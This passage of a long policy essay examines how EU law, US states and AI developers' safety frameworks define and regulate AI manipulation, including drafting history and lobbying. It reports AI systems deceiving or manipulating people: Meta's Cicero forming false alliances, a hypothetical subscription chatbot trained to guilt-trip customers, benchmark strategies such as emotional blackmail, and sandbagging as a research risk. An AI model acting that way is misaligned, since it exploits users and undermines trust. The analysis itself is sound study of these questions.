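4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
5. Compare the results with risk tiers, leaving a safety margin, and release the model only if the risk is acceptable.
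6. Keep monitoring the model after release.

The tests must be reproducible, and their results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to test for most risks. A signatory must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe.

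The rule on tiers matters most for the definition. Each tier must be measurable and describe a model's capabilities, and the signatory must define at least one tier that its model has not reached. A signatory may use other criteria for a systemic risk if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks. Manipulation is one of those four, so a signatory cannot avoid defining tiers for it by arguing that it is too vague to measure.

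But the developer chooses the tiers. One company could set its limit at a model that persuades as well as a professional campaigner, and another at a model that can persuade almost anyone of anything. Both limits are measurable in principle, and the Code does not specify which is right. Tiers also do not have to include propensity, so a developer could base them entirely on how well a model manipulates when told to, even though the customer of the chatbot that acts hurt would care more about how often it does so unprompted.

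### OpenAI drops persuasion

Several developers had written frameworks before the Code existed. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. Persuasion risk was critical if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. This definition was based on how effective the persuasion was and did not require deception or hidden influence.

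OpenAI removed the persuasion category on 15 April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To be tracked, a risk must also meet five criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit the framework but did not explain in detail which criterion it failed.

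Difficulty measuring persuasion was probably not the main obstacle. OpenAI created a group of "research categories" for possible severe risks that did not yet meet the criteria, and said it was still developing ways to evaluate them. The group included long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test). If persuasion had only lacked a good test, it would have belonged there too.

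In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can repair once they appear. But he argued that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it started, and that such a framework should track dangers long before they become serious. His objection is convincing for a model that sways an election, because nobody can easily rerun the vote, but weaker for one that sells someone an unwanted subscription, which a company can refund.

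OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The restrictions would not affect a company that sells subscriptions, and an investigation usually starts after the misuse has begun. In October 2025 OpenAI also added emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests for new models, which is closer to the influence that companion apps have.

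Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised another change, which ended the requirement to test fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular purpose). This matters for manipulation because a company could fine-tune a harmless model to retain customers and end up making them feel guilty.

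### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a point at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale.

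The threshold requires an effect on people but no particular technique, so an unusually good arguer could meet it as easily as a skilled liar. It also concerns misuse in high-stakes contexts. If a chatbot learns by itself that guilt keeps customers from leaving, nobody has clearly misused the model, and a monthly fee is unlikely to count as high-stakes.

Anthropic has not set a threshold of this kind. It acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 but does not appear to have added persuasion or manipulation since.

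Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, allows Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Businesses that build products on Claude may not direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting emotions. That description fits the hurt message well, and the rule applies without any minimum level of harm. But the constitution is Anthropic's own standard for its model, and users cannot enforce it in court.

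Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 focused on cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and had no category for manipulation. Meta refused to sign the Code, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore accepted a duty in Europe to define measurable tiers for manipulation, a risk their own frameworks did not track.

### Can a developer assess manipulation at all?

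Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers to download, made the most direct argument against including manipulation in the Code. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), which commented on the November draft, called large-scale persuasion and manipulation "too context-dependent to be meaningfully evaluated or mitigated at the model level". The same model can help a charity write an honest appeal and a fraudster write a false one. The difference lies in who uses it, what they know about the reader and how they distribute the message, and the developer can't see any of this in advance. This is a particular problem for developers who release models for anyone to download, since they have little control over how people then use them.

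One criterion for choosing risks in the December draft was that methods to assess them existed or could reasonably be developed, and that an assessment by the developer would be meaningful. The experts kept manipulation under this criterion, but conceded that developers might be able to assess some risks without being able to reduce them. In March they removed the practical criteria because these might change and could depend on a signatory's circumstances.

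Researchers have also measured some of what Hugging Face doubted could be measured. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 422*, describes a Chinese assessment of advanced models that treated persuasion and manipulation as a separate risk and included an experiment with about 9,000 participants. A capability tier is feasible because an experimenter can hold the context constant and compare how much different models change people's minds. This only partly answers the objection, because a model's success in changing opinions in an experiment may be a poor predictor of the harm it would do in a real campaign.

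Hugging Face also suspected that the drafters had chosen risks already in large developers' frameworks because those companies would accept them more readily. The removal of discrimination in March 2025 fits this suspicion, but the experts kept manipulation in the final text three months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework.

### Does one user count?

If a model persuades a pensioner to give up her savings, her case alone would fall outside the Code's definition of harmful manipulation, because the model has not targeted a large population and she is probably not a high-stakes decision-maker. The case could still meet the "significant harm" requirement in Article 5.

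The hurt message is harder to classify. If thousands of companies use the same model and it readily makes their customers feel guilty, it influences a large population. The developer could reply that nobody targeted that population and that no strategy connects the messages. This reply would have been weaker under the March draft, which expressly included a model's propensity to manipulate, whatever the intentions of the company using it. But an enforcer would still have had to accept that many small fees add up to significant harm on a large scale.

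OpenAI's threshold is clearly too high for ordinary commercial manipulation to trigger the framework. A million unwanted subscriptions at $15 a month would cost customers $180 million a year, less than 0.2% of $100 billion. A limit this high makes sense for deciding on a step as drastic as withholding a model from everyone.

The Code offers two other ways to take single users into account. Its examples of possible systemic risks include risks to public mental health, so a developer that found its model made many people emotionally dependent could add this to the risks it assesses. It would first have to decide that the risk was systemic, whereas it must assess harmful manipulation in any case. The Code also requires signatories to report serious incidents after they occur, even if only one person is harmed. If a model's involvement leads to a person's death, the developer must report it to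 the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, within 10 days of finding out. For serious harm to a person's health, the limit is 15 days. The final text specifies that this includes mental health, which the March draft did not.

Data on how people use a model could reveal smaller harms earlier. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office, at a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, discussed using such data to monitor models after release and assess systemic risks. A guilt appeal that looks trivial in one conversation may be part of a pattern across a million. Developers have records of most of these conversations or can ask their business customers about them, but the Code's definition of harmful manipulation does not clearly require them to look for such patterns.

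## Which definitional problems recur across the drafts?

The experts drafting the EU's Code of Practice changed its treatment of persuasion twice, and judges in Italy and legislators in France and California had also struggled to say where persuasion ends. Drafters keep disagreeing about five other things: whether the person has to be unaware of the influence, whose intent counts, how to prove an effect, how much harm to require, and whom to protect. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed solutions to all six problems, but several of these proposals fail on a case as simple as the chatbot that acts hurt when a customer cancels.

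### The line with persuasion

One problem is that researchers often use "persuasion" for any attempt to change what people believe or do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), uses the word this way and treats manipulation as the harmful kind of persuasion, in which the influencer deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason. Drafters who adopt this broad sense of "persuasion", as the Code's experts did at first, end up listing honest argument as a danger.

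Better vocabulary does not settle the borderline cases. *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025), a doctoral thesis on EU law, describes French bakeries that spread an artificial smell of fresh bread, which can make passers-by feel hungry and expect too much of a factory-made croissant. Boine calls this a benign example of manipulation. A ban on every influence that gets around people's judgement would cover these bakeries and a good deal of advertising.

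According to Boine, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Robert Noggle have both described a dilemma in defining manipulation. A definition that includes any non-rational influence covers practices that hardly anyone objects to, but one that requires the influence to bypass reasoning altogether misses most manipulation, because a customer who feels guilty is still thinking about her subscription. Boine argues that the Commission ran into this problem in April 2021, when it replaced the leaked draft's "choice architectures" with "subliminal techniques". She suspects that it wanted to keep nudging legal. Nudging, which governments also do, means steering people's decisions by changing how options appear.

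Sunstein's own definition makes manipulation a matter of degree. An influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect. The hurt message fits, since it gives the customer nothing to reflect on except the chatbot's feelings. But the smell of bread also fits, so a judge would have to decide how much reflection is sufficient when someone buys food.

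Noggle's account better explains why one appeal to guilt is manipulative and another is not. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, manipulation induces a "faulty mental state", such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Guilt towards software that has no feelings is misplaced, whereas guilt about a broken promise to a friend may be appropriate. Putting this account in a statute would be risky, however, because courts would have to rule on which emotions are appropriate. If a campaign advertisement made voters afraid of immigration or climate change, a judge would have to decide how afraid they ought to be. Italy's Constitutional Court objected to the crime of *plagio* for much the same reason.

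Therapy raises a different problem, because patients may want to be influenced without being fully aware of it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accepted that manipulation or persuasion can be crucial to some psychiatric treatment, but criticised the European Parliament's proposed exception for therapy. A company might use subliminal techniques freely after writing a therapeutic purpose into its terms of service. The Parliament referred to "approved" purposes but did not specify who would approve them. At the time, only Belgium and Germany among EU countries had national frameworks for assessing digital therapies.

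Accuracy can't separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an article on how the law deals with false output from AI systems, points out that a chatbot can mislead people without stating anything inaccurate. This is a sound objection to laws that treat truthfulness as a safe harbour. Yet barristers and politicians also select true facts to create a one-sided impression, and a ban on doing so would cover most political speech.

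The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act do little to settle the matter for advertisers because their treatment of personalised advertising is circular. They describe it as "not inherently manipulative" provided it does not use manipulative techniques, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which Boine quotes, is more helpful. It distinguishes highly persuasive advertising from manipulation by whether a trader exploits aggregated data about consumers, continuously tests its methods on them and keeps this opaque. The distinction therefore depends largely on what the consumer knows.

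### Must the person be unaware?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in work on technology and autonomy, define manipulation as hidden influence. Franklin and colleagues call this the most influential view in the field. It appeals to drafters because people can neither resist nor agree to influence they don't know about, and because it excludes most open argument. Some version of the requirement that influence be hidden appears in the European television directive of 1989, the Commission's AI proposal, the first Texas bill and Brazil's bill.

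The philosopher Michael Klenk objects that people can recognise manipulation and still give in to it, with guilt trips as the standard example. He concludes that manipulation is "sometimes hidden, always careless", where "careless" means that the manipulator does not care whether the influence gives the other person good reasons. This definition closely fits a model trained only to retain customers, but it would be far too broad as a legal test because it would also cover the composer of an advertising jingle.

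Hidden influence can also be harmless. Leiser (2024), in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, recounts an experiment in which people on a programme to cut down on snacks received text messages. Without telling them, the researchers matched some messages to the kinds of persuasion each person was most susceptible to. These messages worked better, so the hidden technique helped participants do what the programme was for. Recent definitions tend to treat secrecy as typical of manipulation without requiring it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, describes manipulation as something that "often operates covertly".

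#### Two senses of "subliminal"

Legislators who require unawareness usually write "subliminal" and leave it undefined. Boine shows that the EU's translators did not agree on its meaning. A recital in the 2021 proposal referred to techniques acting on people's unconscious in the French version, but to techniques that people do not consciously perceive in the German. A French judge could have read the recital broadly, whereas the German wording suggested a narrow reading.

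The narrow sense is clearer, but it bans things that may hardly work. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, reviewed the research and identified three common subliminal techniques:

- flashing words or images too briefly to notice
- masking a stimulus, for example by playing a message backwards under a song
- conceptual priming, which exposes people to words or images in the hope that related ideas will affect what they do

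In one priming study, people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly to the lift, but later researchers failed to reproduce the result. There is some better evidence for flashed messages. In one experiment, a computer tutor flashed the correct answer for about 33 milliseconds, and learners who were shown it did better than those who were shown no hidden answer. Since this helped the learners, even a truly subliminal stimulus need not be harmful.

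Zhong and colleagues found no concrete evidence that AI systems had manipulated anyone subliminally, and noted that some researchers wanted to remove the term "subliminal" from the AI Act. The one reason they saw to keep it was that perceptual thresholds vary between people, and an AI system could adjust the timing and content of a hidden message to each user.

Franklin and colleagues prefer the broad sense. They define a technique as subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence her, of how it works, or of its effects on her decisions, values or beliefs. By itself, this definition would cover much ordinary advertising, so they add a second test, whether the technique significantly reduces a person's capacity to act in accordance with her own values. This test is the main way to separate manipulation from advertising, and a drafter could also apply it to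 techniques that people notice. Unawareness would then be useful evidence of manipulation, but there would be little reason to require it.

### Whose intent counts?

The Commission's 2021 proposal, China's rule on "design goals" and the Texas law of 2025 all made a company's purpose matter. This approach suits human manipulators, who know what they are doing, but Boine gives several examples of systems that acquired manipulative behaviour nobody had asked for. Meta tried to train Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, to be honest with other players, but it became skilled at deception and formed false alliances to leave its opponents open to attack. Boine calls other cases blurred. A company may optimise its social network's feed for advertising revenue without ever deciding to make anyone addicted, then learn that this is happening and carry on.

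One fix is to infer intent from the system's behaviour. Franklin and colleagues treat a system as manipulative if it acts as though it had an incentive to change a person and were pursuing that change intentionally and covertly. An incentive exists if the behaviour increased the system's reward during training. They take four conditions for intent from the researcher Hal Ashton: the system could have acted differently, can recognise when the outcome occurs, predicts that its action will lead to it, and benefits from it.

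Three of these conditions are fairly easy to apply to the chatbot. It could have simply confirmed the cancellation, it can register that the customer stayed, and training rewarded it when customers stayed. An enforcer would have more trouble showing that it predicted the effect of acting hurt. The covertness requirement is a greater weakness, and the definition's own proponents question it because of guilt trips. If the customer sees through the message, the definition may not cover it.

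*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation by language models, suggests another kind of evidence. One of its 15 strategies is "doubling down", in which a user challenges the model and the model refuses to admit the limits of its position. The definition also requires that the reasoning the model wrote before replying show a plan not to compromise. A court could use such reasoning much as it uses a company's internal emails, though a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. The definition could also wrongly cover a model that correctly insists a vaccine is safe.

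Even if an enforcer proves that a system had intent, someone must still be legally responsible for it. Boine would interpret the AI Act's "purposefully" as covering everything attributable to the company's design, training and deployment of the system, including goals the system acquires by itself, but not the results of cyber attacks or unauthorised modifications. This reading is workable and fits product safety law, under which good intentions do not excuse a producer for a dangerous product. But it leaves "purposefully" with almost no meaning of its own. Zhong and colleagues would more candidly replace the word, so that the ban covers any system that "invokes" manipulative or deceptive techniques.

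The EU legislators kept both "purposefully" and "the objective, or the effect" in the ban, and readers still disagree about whether it requires intent. *Beyond Accuracy* treats the ban as limited to intentional manipulation. The Commission, in its guidelines, and the Future of Privacy Forum read it as applying without intent. Their reading is more convincing because "or the effect" would otherwise be pointless.

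### What would the person otherwise have decided?

An effect standard avoids arguments about intent but requires comparing what a person decided with what they would have decided without the influence. The 2005 Directive, the AI Act and the first Texas bill all refer to a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. Without this condition, a regulator could punish a clumsy message that influenced nobody. But the person's own account of the decision is poor evidence, because people often invent reasons for a decision after making it, as Boine notes.

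It is also unclear what "otherwise" refers to. Boine cites 2008 Gallup surveys in the United States. 40% of respondents said yes when asked whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages, while 63% said no when asked whether the government had the right to prohibit them. The questions differ slightly in substance, but the gap shows how much an answer can depend on the wording. If a campaign used the second wording, an enforcer would have no unframed opinion to compare the result with, because every question frames the issue somehow.

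Cancellation is easier because the enforcer can compare the hurt message with a plain alternative, such as "Your subscription has ended". The law still has to choose the comparison, since the hurt message might seem to have little effect when compared with a chatbot that asks twice whether the customer is sure. A drafter could solve this by naming a neutral comparison in the statute or in guidelines. Experiments may still not produce good enough evidence, but that is more a testing problem than a definitional one.

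The AI Act narrows the comparison by requiring that the technique impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Franklin and colleagues define such a decision by four features: full comprehension of the relevant information and alternatives, accurate and sufficient information, the absence of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and an understanding of how far the AI system is influencing the choice. Hardly anyone meets the standard of full comprehension, even for a phone contract. Requiring the absence of manipulation makes the definition circular, because proving manipulation would then also prove impairment, and the impairment requirement would add nothing. Requiring that people understand the system's influence is more useful, since an enforcer can check what the company told its users.

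Franklin and colleagues also point out that the wording about decisions leaves a gap, because a system may change what people want long before it changes what they do. Over several months, a companion app could make a user prefer its company to that of her friends, so that when she stays for another hour, she is doing what she wants. Franklin and colleagues would therefore ban the material distortion of preferences as well as behaviour. The gap is real, but a music service also changes its listeners' preferences, and they often welcome the change. Legislators would need some way to tell distortion from acquired taste, and the proposal does not supply one.

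### How much harm?

A harm threshold seems like a practical way to handle uncertainty about what counts as manipulation. A customer drawn into a bakery by its smell loses only the price of a croissant, which is too little to meet the threshold, so nobody has to decide whether the smell manipulated her. The EU's legislators settled on "significant harm", and France requires a seriously harmful act or serious damage to health. A threshold also makes very large fines easier to justify.

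One objection, which Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, is that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. They measured effects below the AI Act's threshold partly for this reason and partly because researchers cannot ethically inflict significant harm on participants. An authority that requires evidence of significant harm may therefore have to wait until people have been harmed outside a study.

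The other objection is that manipulation wrongs people even if it leaves them no worse off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many ethicists consider manipulation intrinsically harmful because manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm and distinguish it from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt succeeds and works against the person's interests. On this view, the chatbot wrongs the customer by acting hurt, even if she still cancels.

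The AI Act's threshold of significant harm may not cover some political targeting. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that profiling voters for this purpose could have a "significant effect" on them, the test for some automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation, without causing that level of harm. Psychological damage may be hard to establish because, as Leiser points out, medicine, psychiatry, psychology and law do not share a definition of it.

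If the law banned manipulation whether or not it caused further harm, a failed guilt trip and the loss of someone's savings would count as the same violation. A sensible compromise is to use the amount of harm to set the penalty, not to decide whether there was a violation. The 2005 Directive comes close to this, because a court can order a trader to stop without proof that anyone lost money. The AI Act has a single ban with fines of up to 7% of turnover, which gave legislators a strong reason to keep the threshold for harm high.

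### Which people are vulnerable?

Some drafters avoid the general problem by protecting people who are easier to manipulate. A list of fixed groups is predictable, and a company can often find out whether a user is a child. The AI Act's second ban therefore lists age, disability and a specific social or economic situation, while Washington State's rule protects minors. Boine objects that such lists rest on the assumption that everyone else makes rational decisions when properly informed.

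The Commission has taken a more flexible view in consumer law. Its 2021 guidance calls vulnerability "dynamic and situational", meaning that a person may be vulnerable in one situation but not another. Boine reproduces three of its examples. A trader detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and sends emotional advertisements at that moment. A lender targets someone whom another institution has barred for unpaid debts. A games company uses a player's past spending on random rewards to sell more of them. Only the first example depends on age, and even there the trader exploits the teenager's mood. The guidance isn't binding, and a company can reasonably complain that it cannot know every customer's circumstances, but that complaint is weak in these three cases because the trader already had the information and used it.

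For the AI Act, Franklin and colleagues proposed replacing the Parliament's "personality traits" with "psychological traits", meaning relatively stable characteristics measured or inferred from data. This would have spared legislators from choosing between the five-trait and six-trait models of personality. It would also have covered suggestibility, which matters more for manipulation than traits such as being well organised. But the word "stable" excludes grief, exhaustion and passing loneliness. The 2005 Directive's rules on aggressive practices deal better with a recent bereavement, because they can make it unlawful to exploit a serious misfortune.

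Zhong and colleagues also worry about systems that overlook a vulnerability without exploiting it. They describe a social-skills chatbot for autistic people that learned from ordinary conversations and makes jokes that a user may take literally and act on. They would keep a system designed for a vulnerable group off the market unless it met requirements tailored to that group. This may be a good safety rule, but the chatbot has not manipulated anyone, and adding the rule to a ban on manipulation would make the ban harder to interpret.

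### Lists of techniques

Zhong and colleagues also tried to make the ban more concrete by listing five psychological tendencies that manipulative systems might exploit: judging by resemblance to a stereotype, giving too much weight to examples that come easily to mind, sticking too closely to the first number seen, preferring to leave things as they are, and following the crowd. Their clearest example is Uber, which queued up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended, which made it easiest to keep working.

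As a legal test, the list is both too wide and too narrow. It covers a seller who opens with a high price (the third tendency) and a website that displays customer ratings (the fifth). But it omits guilt, so the hurt message falls outside it unless an enforcer argues that the message exploits the customer's preference for leaving things as they are. The list is presented as a practical guide and is not meant to be exhaustive. It comes from research on errors of judgement, which deals less with emotional pressure.

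*CogManip* has a rule on "emotional blackmail", which covers a system that uses guilt or moral burden to force a compromise, for example by implying that a refusal will harm innocent people. A message expressing hurt is a mild version of this. India's regulators had already banned guilt as a sales technique in 2023. Their ban is easier to enforce because it describes what appears on the screen instead of the psychology behind it.

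### A ban that avoids the word

Boine would remove the term "manipulation" from the law because scholars cannot agree on what it means. She defines manipulation philosophically as using someone "as a means against themselves". Her legal rule would ban AI systems that use techniques or information beyond a person's knowledge, if these are likely to cause a decision the person would not otherwise have made and the decision serves the interests of an operator of the system. The rule has no harm threshold, and an operator's interests include goals that the system acquires while pursuing the operator's own goals.

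This proposal would be easier for a judge to apply, because what a customer knew is easier to establish than what she perceived unconsciously, and a company's financial interest is usually plain. The hurt message would probably qualify if the customer did not know that the company had trained its model to keep her. But the company could add a notice that its assistant may use emotional appeals to retain customers. She would then know about the technique, but the guilt might work just as well.

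The proposal may also ban too much. Suppose an online shop uses sales data to recommend a better raincoat than the one a visitor was looking at. The visitor doesn't know about the data, buys the raincoat and is happy with it, and the shop makes a profit. This meets all of Boine's legal conditions, even though nobody has used the visitor against herself. The philosophical definition excludes this case, but the legal wording omits the part that does so. Adding "against the person's interests" would exclude the raincoat case but bring back the leaked draft's problem of deciding what is to somebody's detriment.

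### What each drafting solution lets through

Legislators have mostly chosen simpler approaches than these. Some cover manipulation only when it is used to obtain consent, as California did when it made agreements obtained through dark patterns invalid. This works well for personal data because privacy law already defines valid consent, and the remedy is to treat the agreement as invalid. The table compares this approach with four others.

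| Solution and example | What it solves | What it lets through | The chatbot that acts hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklist (India's guidelines) | An enforcer can compare the screen with the list, without proving an effect | New techniques, and old ones that a company redesigns to fall just outside an entry | Covered, because the list names guilt |
| Borrowed consumer-law test (the AI Act's definition of distortion) | It separates manipulation from honest offers, using terms that courts know | Slow changes in preferences, and effects that are too hard to prove | Covered only if the message impairs the ability to decide |
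| Intent requirement (Texas, 2025) | It protects companies from liability for accidents and reduces free-speech objections | Techniques that a model learns without anyone choosing them | Covered only if staff wrote the message or knowingly kept it, under a law that also bans this kind of conduct |
| Harm threshold (the AI Act) | It excludes trivial influence and helps justify heavy fines | Small losses spread over many people, and loss of autonomy without other damage | Probably not covered, because one monthly fee is too little |
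| Restriction to consent (California's privacy law) | It relies on an existing standard and has a simple remedy | Pressure to buy, keep paying or keep chatting | Not covered, because the company wants her money and not her data |

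## Was the definition the cause, or lobbying and politics?

A law may omit some conduct because nobody could define it or because somebody wanted it left out. Drafters may also cut a clause because another law covers the same conduct, because a constitution or treaty limits what they can ban, or as part of a bargain over something else. Several of these explanations can be true of the same text, but they lead to different expectations.

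| Explanation | When the text changes | Reasons drafters give | What replaces the old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | After criticism of particular words | A named term is unclear | A clearer term for roughly the same conduct |
| Industry pressure | After meetings, letters or a campaign | Cost, innovation or legal certainty | Weaker rules where most revenue is at stake, even if the old ones were clear |
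| Overlap | When drafters compare the text with other laws | Another law already applies | A carve-out, or an amendment to the other law |
| Limits on powers | After legal advice or a judgment | A constitution or treaty forbids more | Wording close to what courts have upheld |
| Bargaining | Late in the negotiations or near a deadline | Often none specific to the clause | A clause that changes or disappears along with others |

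The replacement wording is usually the best evidence of whether a definition was changed because it was vague or because of lobbying and politics. If vagueness was the problem, drafters should have kept the parts that were already clear. Complaints about vagueness are weaker evidence because anyone can make them, including a company that would dislike the clause just as much if it were clear.

### Explanations other than lobbying

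Vagueness best explains the end of *plagio* in Italy. The Constitutional Court gave detailed reasons, no industry had a stake in the offence, and parliament later used a fuller definition for a related crime. Vagueness also partly explains the wording of Japan's law on donations, since the government called "mind control" too hard to define and then listed specific practices.

Vague definitions explain the American cases less well. California's legislators removed a fairly precise ban on unpredictable rewards from SB 243 along with the vague words about engagement. Texas dropped a clause that relied on an existing list of deceptive practices. California's privacy agency replaced a specific rule against wording that "guilts or shames" people with a more general test of whether a design impairs choice.

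Overlap with existing law is most convincing as an explanation in France, where senators in 2001 extended the existing offence of abuse of weakness to cover what the rejected offence would have covered. In 2022, the EU's negotiators excluded from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act whatever two older laws covered, but did not strengthen either law.

Constitutional limits help explain why Texas's HB 149 resembles a ban on incitement, but Capriglione rewrote the bill after a political backlash, not a court ruling, which suggests that politics prompted the change. Legal advice had a more direct effect in France in 2023, when the government narrowed its draft on psychological subjection after the Conseil d'Etat objected to its scope.

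Bargaining is the hardest explanation to test because it leaves few documents. In the final talks on the AI Act, negotiators dropped the Parliament's proposal to protect people with exploitable personality traits. They may have traded it for something else or thought it unclear, and the published texts don't show which.

### Lobbying over the AI Act

Many of the figures on lobbying in Brussels come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Its *Big Tech’s last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* reports that 66% of the meetings members of the Parliament held on the Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, compared with 86% for high-level Commission officials. The group also used a freedom-of-information request to obtain a document in which Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of proposed changes.

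These figures measure access and effort, but they do not show which changes lawmakers accepted. The group does not link Meta's 134 pages to the ban on manipulation, and says the companies concentrated on foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* attributes two earlier results to lobbying: a delay in regulating general-purpose AI and a narrower definition of "AI system". The narrower definition could have weakened the ban without anyone mentioning manipulation, because the ban applies only to AI systems.

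Academic work does not fill the gap. Padeiro's 2024 thesis, *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act*, examines how five large technology companies lobbied the Council, but it assumes that they had influence, so it is weak evidence that they did.

#### A request about the manipulation clause

One lobbying document addresses the manipulation clause directly. In *AI Act trilogues* (2023), published in October 2023, two months before the final deal, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that represents national industry bodies and large companies, asked negotiators to keep the Parliament's acknowledgement that lawful advertising is not a "subliminal technique". The final law, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 29*, states that common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, should not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the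 law.

The association therefore got roughly what it wanted, but the Council had put a very similar statement in its own recital in December 2022, ten months before the request. At most, DIGITALEUROPE helped preserve a protection that both institutions already supported.

It was less successful in asking for the Parliament's exception for therapy to cover every medical purpose recognised in EU medical device law, including diagnosis and monitoring. Negotiators instead reduced the exception to a statement in the recital.

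In its section on prohibited practices, DIGITALEUROPE objects to the Parliament's bans on some biometric systems and on emotion recognition, but does not ask negotiators to delete "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", the Parliament's main addition to the manipulation clause.

#### The argument about legal certainty

DIGITALEUROPE (2021) supported a ban on practices "proven to be particularly harmful", but wanted those practices clearly defined so that the ban would not accidentally cover acceptable uses of AI. This concern is reasonable given the size of the fines, because a company that can't tell whether its recommendation system is manipulative may withdraw a useful product.

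Governments make the same argument. In comments published by the Council of the EU in 2026, Finland opposed adding new prohibitions to the AI Act, arguing that this would reduce predictability and could delay the rest of the package. Ireland supported the new bans on sexual images that legislators later adopted.

However, legal certainty does not always favour the narrower text. Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament* reports that industry groups urged the Parliament not to depart significantly from the Commission's proposal and to consider how amendments would affect legal certainty. They were writing about the Act as a whole. On manipulation, the Commission's text was the less certain one, because it did not define "materially distort" and the Parliament later added a definition.

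#### Why a simple lobbying story fails

The Parliament widened the list of banned techniques despite that appeal. It had also heard from Access Now (2021), a digital rights group that criticised the shortcomings of the manipulation ban and called for additional prohibitions. If industry access had decided the outcome, the ban should have shrunk between 2021 and 2023.

One possible reason is that companies cared more about foundation models and spent little effort on this clause. Another is that the Parliament's "significant harm" threshold made the longer list of techniques easier to accept. These documents do not show that anyone asked for the threshold in exchange for the longer list.

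The largest cut, and the hardest to explain, came in April 2021, when the Commission replaced "choice architectures" with "subliminal techniques". This was about four months before DIGITALEUROPE and Access Now made their submissions. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, reports that 37 of the 56 members of the Commission's expert group on AI represented the technology industry. But the Commission set up that group in 2018 and still drafted the broad ban that leaked in 2021, so the group's membership cannot explain why the ban then shrank. Companies may have objected in private, or the Commission's own lawyers or other departments may have objected. The available evidence is not enough to establish the motive.

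### Two risks in the Code of Practice

The strongest evidence that lobbying changed a text concerns discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes papers that Google and Microsoft submitted to EU governments about the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Both companies argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk, and the third draft made that specific change. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the identical wording as a sign of coordination, though both companies could have copied it from a trade association.

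The experts who drafted the Code cited overlap with other laws, but manipulation also overlaps with other laws, and they kept it on the compulsory list. Corporate Europe Observatory reports no request from Google or Microsoft to remove manipulation. Hugging Face objected unsuccessfully to including it. Perhaps Google and Microsoft had more influence, or perhaps the experts thought manipulation depended more on the capabilities of advanced models.

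Developers had better access to the drafting. They attended dedicated workshops with the working group chairs, which some 350 other organisations could not attend. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers, but they did so only in number.

Developers also had unusual leverage because the Code is voluntary and would achieve little if none of them signed it. Even so, the final text did not satisfy Meta, which refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures that went beyond the AI Act (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

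### Opposition to the Digital Fairness Act

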